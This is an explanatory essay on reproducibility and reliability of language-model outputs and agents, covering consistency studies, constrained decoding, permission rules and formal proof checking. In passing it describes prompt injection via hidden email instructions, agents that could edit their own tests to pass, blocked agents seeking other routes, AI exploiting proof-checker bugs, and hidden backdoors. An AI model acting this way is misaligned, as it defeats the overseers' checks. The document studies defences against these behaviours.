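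Some measurements support that ranking. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) studied systems that look up documents to answer questions. It ran the whole evaluation three times at temperature 0.7 with Llama-3.1-8B and QwQ-32B. The differences between runs were small compared with the drop in accuracy from rewording the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 94.4% of questions correctly in their original wording but scored 84.6% on a stricter measure that takes paraphrases into account. Qwen3-32B fell from 100% to 93.6% with reasoning and from 92.5% to 76.7% without it.

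Rewording prompts doesn't always have a measurable overall effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, replaced 262 prompts with paraphrases that two other models had judged equivalent, and detected no reliable overall shift in the choices of four models. But individual answers can flip in both directions while overall rates stay level, so the result is less reassuring for someone who relies on a single answer.

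*Stochastic CHAOS* argues from such sensitivity that a single deterministic answer per prompt hides risk, because rare dangerous answers show up only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompt. This is a strong objection to testing a system at temperature 0 and then running it at a higher setting. The objection is weaker if the system is also deterministic in use, because the rare answer then can't appear on the prompts that testers tried. It can still appear on the many slightly different prompts that users will send.

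### The same wording and the same meaning

*Stochastic CHAOS* calls identical output on every run "bitwise determinism" and describes two weaker goals. Distributional reproducibility requires only that each answer keep appearing with the same frequency. Semantic stability, which is all many users need, requires the meaning or outcome to stay the same even if the wording changes.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) measured meaning directly in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They took 15 questions about the H5N1 bird flu virus, such as whether a mother can pass it to her baby by breastfeeding, from public discussions on Reddit. They sent each question to each model 30 times at temperature 1.0. They did the same with five versions of each question that asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as working step by step, for a total of 5,400 answers.

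They turned every answer into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After rescaling, the average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5's answers averaged about 1,600 tokens, so with random sampling two were unlikely to match word for word. A bitwise test would have failed both models even though their answers stayed close in content.

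The rescaling inflates the scores by giving unrelated answers 0.5 instead of 0. GPT-5's 0.932 corresponds to a raw similarity of 0.864. Two long answers could also share most of their content and still disagree on the one point that matters to the reader. The scores across the five reasoning styles, 0.962 and 0.966, need more caution because Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the 30 answers for each style before comparing styles. Averaging removes much of the variation that a person who asks once would encounter. They also did not check whether the answers were true, and recommend that experts do so before anyone presents either model as a safe source of health information.

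In a device assessment, an organisation can compare labels and cited passages directly, as Suzuki did, without embeddings.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling, and defined twelve metrics, each scaled so that 1 is the best score.

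| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence is between runs |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
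| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to the actual outcome, by squared error |
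| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Besides the five identical runs, they gave each agent five rewordings of every task, written to resemble casual typing. They also made tool calls fail 20% of the time and changed data formats. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model judged rule violations.

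Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores for handling reworded prompts range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes.

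Newer models estimated their overall success rate better than older models did, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster.

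The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that unpredictable failures might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. For high-stakes autonomous work, they put the accuracy needed at 99.9% to 99.999%.

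The final version also corrected the metric for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with rate *p*, the variance of its pass-or-fail results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. The corrected score subtracts the actual share of that maximum from 1:

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = 1 - 4p + 4p^2 = (2p-1)^2$$

The original formula used the slightly larger variance estimate meant for estimating a population's variance from a sample, and divided it by *p*(1 − *p*). With five runs, the result was 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed. The formula then subtracted this from 1 and replaced the negative result with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded twice. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

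An agent that always fails still gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, since (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. Princeton acknowledges this, and it affects the results. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55.

A fully deterministic agent in an unchanging environment would score 1 for consistency on every task, because its five runs would be identical. If determinism raised the least accurate agent's overall consistency score from 0.72 to 1 and changed nothing else, that agent's overall reliability would rise from 0.69 to 0.78, just above the 0.77 of an agent that solves three times as many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could game the metrics without fixing the underlying failures.

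### Disagreement between runs as a warning

Variation can also be useful, because a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers vary. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required facts from several documents. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs, it was right on 82% to 87% of questions, depending on the model. When it took four or more, it was right on 41% to 65%.

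Mehta then simulated a simple rule: run the agent three times and answer only if all three answers agree.

| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The rule triples the cost and leaves many questions for someone else to answer. It helped three of the models considerably and Gemini hardly at all, while taking the majority answer added two points at most. Much of the effect comes from difficulty, since hard questions cause both errors and disagreement. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between disagreement and errors weakened, and for Claude it disappeared. This matters less when using disagreement as a warning sign, because a user usually doesn't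 know in advance which questions are hard.

How much consistency tells us about correctness also depends on what is compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents whose runs used the same tools in the same order were right 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for less consistent ones. Differences in the details they passed to the tools had no clear relation to success. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a grading model called Jev five times over a set of chemistry answers. Only 2.9% of verdicts changed between runs, and in all of those Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. A reviewer with limited time could sensibly start with those.

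Agreement between a model's answers is much less informative than disagreement. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 random samples. They tested a standard error-detection method that measures disagreement between samples, and scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors.

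That failure follows almost by definition, because repeated errors contain no disagreement to measure. More worryingly, across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for current models, which are much stronger than those tested, measuring disagreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

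Determinism can remove the variation between runs that warns of errors without removing the errors themselves. Mehta repeated 20 of the questions at different temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, Claude took an average of 1.7 different paths per question and Gemini took 2.2. At 0, both took exactly one path per question, but accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini, though the sample is small.

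An organisation with its own deterministic server can have repeatable outputs and still learn from how answers vary. Random sampling is repeatable if the seed is recorded and the arithmetic is fixed, although *Stochastic CHAOS* excludes it from its definition of bitwise determinism. The operator can run a request with seeds 1, 2 and 3, see whether the answers agree, and reproduce each one later for an auditor. Customers of most commercial services can also get varied answers, but they can't reproduce them.

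### What identical outputs are evidence of

When a test case is repeated, an identical output is good evidence that the model, software, settings and input have not changed in any way that affected that case. If the system is known to be deterministic, a different output proves that something has changed. Repeating test cases is therefore an easy and sensitive way to detect unannounced changes, but it doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

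When an expert has already checked an output, determinism also lets that check apply to later runs. If a manufacturer reruns an unchanged file and gets the same bytes, nobody needs to reread the draft to see whether it has changed. The manufacturer can skip that part of the review as long as the requirement and the facts about the device are also the same.

Giving the same output every time is not evidence that the first answer was right, or that the system will handle the next document equally well. Its value therefore depends heavily on how often the exact same input recurs. A manufacturer that reassesses the same files after every software update could save a lot of work. A public chat service, whose users rarely phrase a question the same way twice, would benefit mainly when its engineers need to reproduce a fault.

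## Can unacceptable outputs be blocked by fixed rules?

A fixed rule applies even to outputs that nobody has seen before, whereas repeating an output exactly gives no protection on a new input. A program can block every label that is not on the permitted list, every payment over $5,000 and every code change that touches a forbidden folder. But it can't detect that "Satisfied" is the wrong label for a particular glucose meter, because that label is on the permitted list.

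The model's output can still vary under fixed rules. The rules can apply to each token as the model writes, to each action before an agent takes it, or to a finished result before an organisation adopts it.

### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding enforces a format during writing. The operator supplies a schema, which lists a record's fields and their permitted values, or a grammar, which gives the rules for building valid text. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to sum to one. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the model's probability for token *i* and *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token is

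$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call the sum in the denominator the feasible mass. If it is close to 1, masking changes little. It is often small at the start of a record, where the format requires a brace but the model is more likely to begin with "The answer is".

Suppose the schema allows the labels "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine", and the model is about to generate the label. It gives "Satisfied" a probability of 0.16, "Not" 0.48 and "Cannot" 0.16, and spreads the other 0.20 over tokens such as "Partly". The feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens, is 0.80, so masking the other tokens raises the three probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

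Suppose also that the requirement concerns a feature this meter doesn't have. After "Not", the model would write "applicable" 90% of the time and "satisfied" 10%. The schema has no "Not applicable" label, so the mask leaves only "satisfied". After "Cannot", the model always writes "determine".

| Label | Probability without a mask | Rescaled over the three whole labels | Probability with masking |
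|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.160 | 0.435 | 0.2 |
| Not satisfied | 0.048 | 0.130 | 0.6 |
| Cannot determine | 0.160 | 0.435 | 0.2 |

The third column shows what would happen if the model wrote freely and a program discarded every answer except the three labels. Masking turns the least likely of these labels into the most likely, because the mask is applied to the first token without regard to what the model would write next.

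The guarantee covers only the form of an output, and only if the model finishes it. A constrained model can get stuck repeating itself, and small models do so more often, according to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025). Commercial providers also refuse some schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on schemas from real use and counted 245 genuine rejections, more than half of them due to limits on size or compilation.

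The surrounding software also affects how often outputs are valid. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) built five business tasks in six ways in Python, using the same model and schemas. All six versions requested structured output. Three produced valid records nearly every time, but only 68.4% of outputs across all six were valid.

### Correcting the distortion

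In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding to correct this distortion. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token, would produce a valid output. In the label example, the chance is 0.1 for "Not" and 1 for the other two, which gives the third column of the table. For a real grammar, nobody can compute these chances exactly because that would require summing over every possible continuation, so they are estimated from earlier samples.

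The estimates build up slowly. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Parser Already Knows* that the method took about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full grammar for database queries. Their system, SHIM, trains a small model once per grammar to predict the chance from information the masking program already has.

The distortion was measured as a divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The label example scores 0.48 (with natural logarithms). In tests of an older model, Mistral-7B, on 14 small grammars, plain masking scored between 0.006 and 0.522. SHIM's main versions cut the average to between a fifth and a quarter of plain masking's, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking was best on one.

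The distortion can range from negligible to severe, depending on the grammar. Correcting it restores the model's original relative probabilities for the valid outputs, which may still favor a wrong one. In the label example, adding "Not applicable" to the schema would be simpler and better.

### Does a strict format make answers worse?

Researchers have compared free answers, answers to a prompt that requests the format, and answers to the same prompt with masking. They disagree about where the loss occurs.

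Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026) blame the request, while Verma (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026) and Reddy and colleagues blame the masking.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Points lost by asking for the format | Further points lost by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Mathematics, science, logic puzzles | 3.9 on average | 1.6 on average |
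| Reddy and colleagues | Six open-weight, 1 to 14 billion parameters | Competition mathematics | 0.2 to 5.2 | 9 to 28 |
| Verma | Three open-weight, 8 to 20 billion parameters | School mathematics | Between a gain of 5.7 and a loss of 3.4 | 1.2 to 25.3 |

Part of the explanation is probably whether the format leaves room for reasoning before the answer. Lee and colleagues used formats with a reasoning field before the answer, whereas Reddy and colleagues illustrate theirs with a record that holds only the answer. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), small models answered 26.8% of questions correctly with an answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for a rationale, and 40.7% when the constraint applied only after a delay. The effect also depends on the model. When Verma kept the task and schema the same, masking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

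Whichever side is right, the remedy is to let the model answer freely first and then fill in the form with its draft in view. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, this approach averaged 43.5% accuracy across six models and four sets of problems, compared with 32.9% for ordinary masking. Lee and colleagues found that writing first and formatting second significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Designers of schemas for device judgments would therefore do well to put the reason before the label.

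The loss may already be disappearing in stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average when Lee and colleagues forced them to write JSON, the most common format for such records. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when forced to write XML, a less common format. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which are valid text but not answers.

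Masking can also help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that masking benefits small models more than large ones when the constraint matches the language the task requires. In Verma's tests, masking slowed generation moderately, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

### A valid record can still be wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from text. Nearly all the records followed the schema, but the best model on ordinary text got only 83.0% of the individual values right, and the best on meeting transcripts got 23.7%. The scoring is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", so these figures overstate the practical errors. But some values were plainly unsupported, such as the occupation "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country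 music artist".

The same gap appears when a model calls a tool. In Verma's test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote every call in valid form even without an enforced schema, and enforcing one left its accuracy at 55.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of calls in valid form from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Mistral-7B called a tool in more than half of the cases where no tool was suitable. A schema for tool calls can't prevent this error, because the model shouldn't have made a call at all.

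An organisation that tracks only the share of valid records would miss all of this. *The Constraint Tax* proposes also tracking the share that are valid but wrong, which requires a way to find the wrong ones.

### Permission rules on actions

An agent's operator can list every tool it may use, though not every text it might write, so a permission rule can check each proposed tool call before it runs. In *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, the rule takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns allow, ask a person, or deny. Hard safety checks come first, and restrictions for the current task take precedence over broader permissions. For example, if a user has allowed all file operations, a ban on deleting system files still applies.

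*Trident* (2026) divides the authority to write such rules between an administrator and a language model. The administrator writes a root policy before deployment, and neither the agent nor its user can change it. In the paper's example, an office agent may send mail within the company and to known vendors, and may pay at most $5,000 to a vendor on file. Within these limits, the language model writes a narrower policy for each task from the user's request. The root policy still applies if that model makes a mistake.

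This protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. If an incoming email contains hidden instructions to pay $20,000 to a stranger, the payment fails even if the agent tries to make it. But a payment of $4,900 to a real vendor for goods that nobody ordered would go through.

A rule that blocks that payment would have to depend on what the user wanted, which a program can't determine from the amount and the name. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses a language model to read the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and earlier results, and to assign attributes to the call. Fixed rules then turn the attributes into a verdict, so the same call can get a different verdict only if the model assigns it different attributes. This is still harder to attack than a model that simply approves or refuses, because the attacker has to get the model to assign a whole set of attributes that satisfies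 an allow rule.

When *MetaPermit* denies a call, it gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else and keep working. A blocked agent will therefore look for other ways to reach the same goal, and the rules have to cover those too.

### An experiment with fixed steps

Rules can also prescribe the order of an agent's actions. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether such rules make agents more repeatable on two tasks, each with four steps in a fixed order. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of them with deliberately invalid data, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses.

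The first set of constraints allowed exactly one tool at each step, checked the tool's output before the agent could move on, and limited the number of retries. The second set also required the agent to submit a plan listing its steps and tools in a fixed format before any tool ran, and a program rejected any plan that didn't match the permitted sequence. Dhage ran each combination 100 times and counted the runs whose complete record matched the most common record exactly.

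| Task | Model | No constraints | First constraints | With checked plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Clauses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans | Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Clauses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first constraints significantly improved repeatability in one case and made it worse in two. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. With or without constraints, the successful runs used nearly the same tools in the same order and gave nearly the same outputs, but one plan might contain "load_document" and another "Load Document". A single such difference meant that the plans didn't count as a match.

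The plan check removed the differences partly because, once a plan passed, the system logged the standard list of steps and tools instead of the model's own words. The increase from 0.38 to 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that the agent behaved more consistently. The 0.98 is more informative because it reflects two runs in which the model failed to call the required tool even after retries.

The check is useful because it stops a run with a forbidden plan before the agent uses any tools. But both tasks had one correct path that Dhage could write down in advance, and the agents completed at least 97% of runs successfully even without constraints. The experiment didn't test tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Compared with no constraints, the full set reduced token use by about 15% with both models, but it made Qwen 14% to 25% faster and Gemma 41% to 47% slower.

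### The Deterministic Envelope

In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue that an organisation should let the model vary freely between two controlled points rather than try to fix each step. They call this a Deterministic Envelope.

The work starts from a controlled input state, such as the approved version of a program and a written requirement. Before the run, people decide which properties of the result matter and what conditions it must meet, and they record the prompt, model version and settings. The model may then take any steps, and everything it produces counts as a draft. An exit check compares the draft with the conditions. If the draft passes, it becomes the new official state, from which the next piece of work can start; otherwise the official state stays as it was.

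Let π(*y*) be the list of those properties for a result *y*. Two results are *process-equivalent* if their lists are the same:

$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

With *C* as the set of conditions, the exit check accepts a result exactly when its properties satisfy them:

$$\text{accept } y \iff \pi(y) \models C$$

Two results can both be accepted without being equivalent. If the conditions allow any software library on an approved list, one run may add a library from the list and another may add none. Both pass, but the new dependency is one of the listed properties, so the organisation could get a different program depending on the run. Mandl and colleagues suggest tighter limits, a comparison of several runs or human review where this matters.

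Their example is a coding agent that adds a check on international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment service. The requirement is that the service must reject an invalid IBAN with error code 422. A change has to meet seven conditions:

| | Condition | How the exit check tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service rejects invalid IBANs with code 422 | Acceptance tests for this requirement |
| 2 | Everything that worked before still works | Existing regression tests |
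| 3 | The change adds no library outside the approved list | Comparison with the list |
| 4 | The public interface stays the same | Comparison of the interface descriptions |
| 5 | There are no new security findings of medium or higher severity | Automatic code analysis, compared with earlier results |
| 6 | The change stays inside the payments folder | Comparison of file paths |
| 7 | The acceptance tests are unchanged | Comparison of the test files |

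In the first run, the agent writes the check itself and meets all seven conditions. In the second, it uses an outside library that is not on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the code even though it may work. In the third, the agent writes quite different code with the same listed properties as the first, so the two results are process-equivalent.

A program can determine whether a change adds an unapproved library, alters the interface, modifies files outside its folder or edits the protected tests, so reviewers don't need to check for these. The acceptance tests, regression tests and code analysis are weaker because they cover only the cases and faults that somebody thought of.

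A property that nobody lists goes unchecked, however strict the other conditions are. In the example, nobody considered whether the service should accept lowercase letters in IBANs, and neither the requirement nor the tests settle it. One version of the code may accept "de" at the start of a German IBAN and another may reject it, yet both meet all seven conditions. They also count as process-equivalent because no listed property distinguishes them, even though the difference could cause a customer's payment to fail.

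Mandl and colleagues propose the Envelope as a concept and haven't tested it. No experiment yet shows where the exit checks should go or how much they improve results over simpler arrangements.

### Effects that nobody can undo

An exit check protects the official state only if nothing important happens before it. A program can discard a draft, and a database can reverse an unfinished transaction, but nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Some effects allow compensation, such as a refund for a wrong charge. For the rest, the check has to come before the action. Mandl and colleagues suggest different treatment according to how easy a result is to check and to reverse:

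| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Wide freedom, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with samples or a review afterwards |
| Irreversible | Narrow freedom, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no language model at run time |

A draft judgment on a medical device is hard to check but easy to discard until the manufacturer relies on it. Once it supports a product on sale, its consequences may be irreversible, so under this scheme a person would have to approve it before then.

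Coding agents put their checks in different places, according to the documentation that Mandl and colleagues consulted in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code checks individual actions and can add a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an action can reach. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and for which actions need approval. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on an isolated copy of the code with restricted network access, and can't approve or merge its own changes. Isolation allows the agent more freedom, because most mistakes stay inside the copy.

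Claude Code can also let a second model decide some approvals. That check is not a fixed rule, and Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check can reliably contain errors.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to set the $5,000 limit, keep the list of vendors up to date and take responsibility for both. United Nations University treats choosing an agent's tools, and deciding which actions need approval, as governance as well as engineering. The agent must not make these choices. In the IBAN example, it has no write access to the acceptance tests or the list of approved libraries, because an agent that can edit its tests can pass them without doing the work.

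Many organisations already have regression tests, approved libraries and protected folders, so for a new requirement they may need to write only the acceptance tests. But no program will detect that these tests don't cover lowercase letters. When a customer complains, someone who understands payments has to decide what the service should do, and someone has to add the condition. The new condition applies only to later changes, so the organisation also has to decide what to do about code that has already passed.

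## Can a checker find the wrong outputs?

A checker can detect that "Satisfied" is the wrong label for a particular meter only if it has something to compare the label with. The strongest checkers compare an output with a complete formal statement of what it must be. Weaker ones compare it with a few known answers, a source text, other runs of the same model or a second model's opinion. An organisation can drop more of its review when the comparison is stronger.

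### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics is the best case for replacing people with a checker. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps for people to check by hand, so software checks them. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel determines whether each proof is valid.

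Suppose a model has to prove that 3 is odd. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, so the proof has to supply *k*. If the model supplies 2, the kernel computes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and rejects the proof. If it supplies 1, the kernel accepts. The kernel's result doesn't depend on the model's temperature or how many wrong values it tried first, so randomness in the model affects only how long it takes to find a proof.

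On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had made the proof with the model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains why. The maintainers' checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier in a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

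| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
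| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Torres describes a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, that appeared on the same day without a machine-checkable certificate. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

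The programs replaced the expert referees who would otherwise have had to read the proof to confirm that the theorem is true. Experts still had to vet the theorem's statement, but it is short and mathematicians can reuse it for every future attempt at a proof. Torres points out that the checks don't explain why the theorem is true.

### When the proof checker has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. An independent checker, nanoda, did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug and also accepted the false proof.

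The developers published a fix one hour after they received a minimal example. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work, because the false proof needed two different bugs. He adds that users must keep both programs up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had adapted that part from the kernel, so the three checkers gave less protection than three independently written ones would have.

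The software around a checker can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used for the Riemann proof. Separate checkers had accepted his exported file, so he didn't have to rely on Lean's display.

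Powerful AI models made these problems more urgent because they are good at finding bugs and might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being told to. His answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. The guarantee depends only on ordinary set theory being sound, which most mathematicians take for granted. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

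### The specification gap

A proof shows that an output meets its specification, but the specification may not express what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts a proof of the wrong statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the natural numbers and prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem. For any theorem that Mathlib doesn't already state, it requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

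In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant a verified main theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

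Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem that classifies all finite simple groups. The definitions in the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

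The proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise in Lean its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published result was narrower than the announcement suggested. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem in Lean is still proved, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument holds.

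Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program can therefore translate every text perfectly, but this doesn't prevent an expert from reading one formal statement and confirming that it is the right one.

Software specifications are usually harder to get right than mathematical statements. Suppose a program is meant to identify leap years, and its specification is "every year divisible by 4". A proof checker would accept a program that follows this rule, but the program would wrongly identify 2100 as a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

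A model can help translate ordinary language into a formal specification, but then someone has to check the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that such translations usually have valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation can give false assurance. One of the studies found that blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete its task safely.

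### "Guaranteed safe AI" and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems' effects on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

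For an agent that makes payments, the world model could describe the accounts and the permitted transfers, and the specification could forbid any overdraft. The verifier would then have to show that no sequence of permitted transfers could cause an overdraft.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a malicious behaviour in a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

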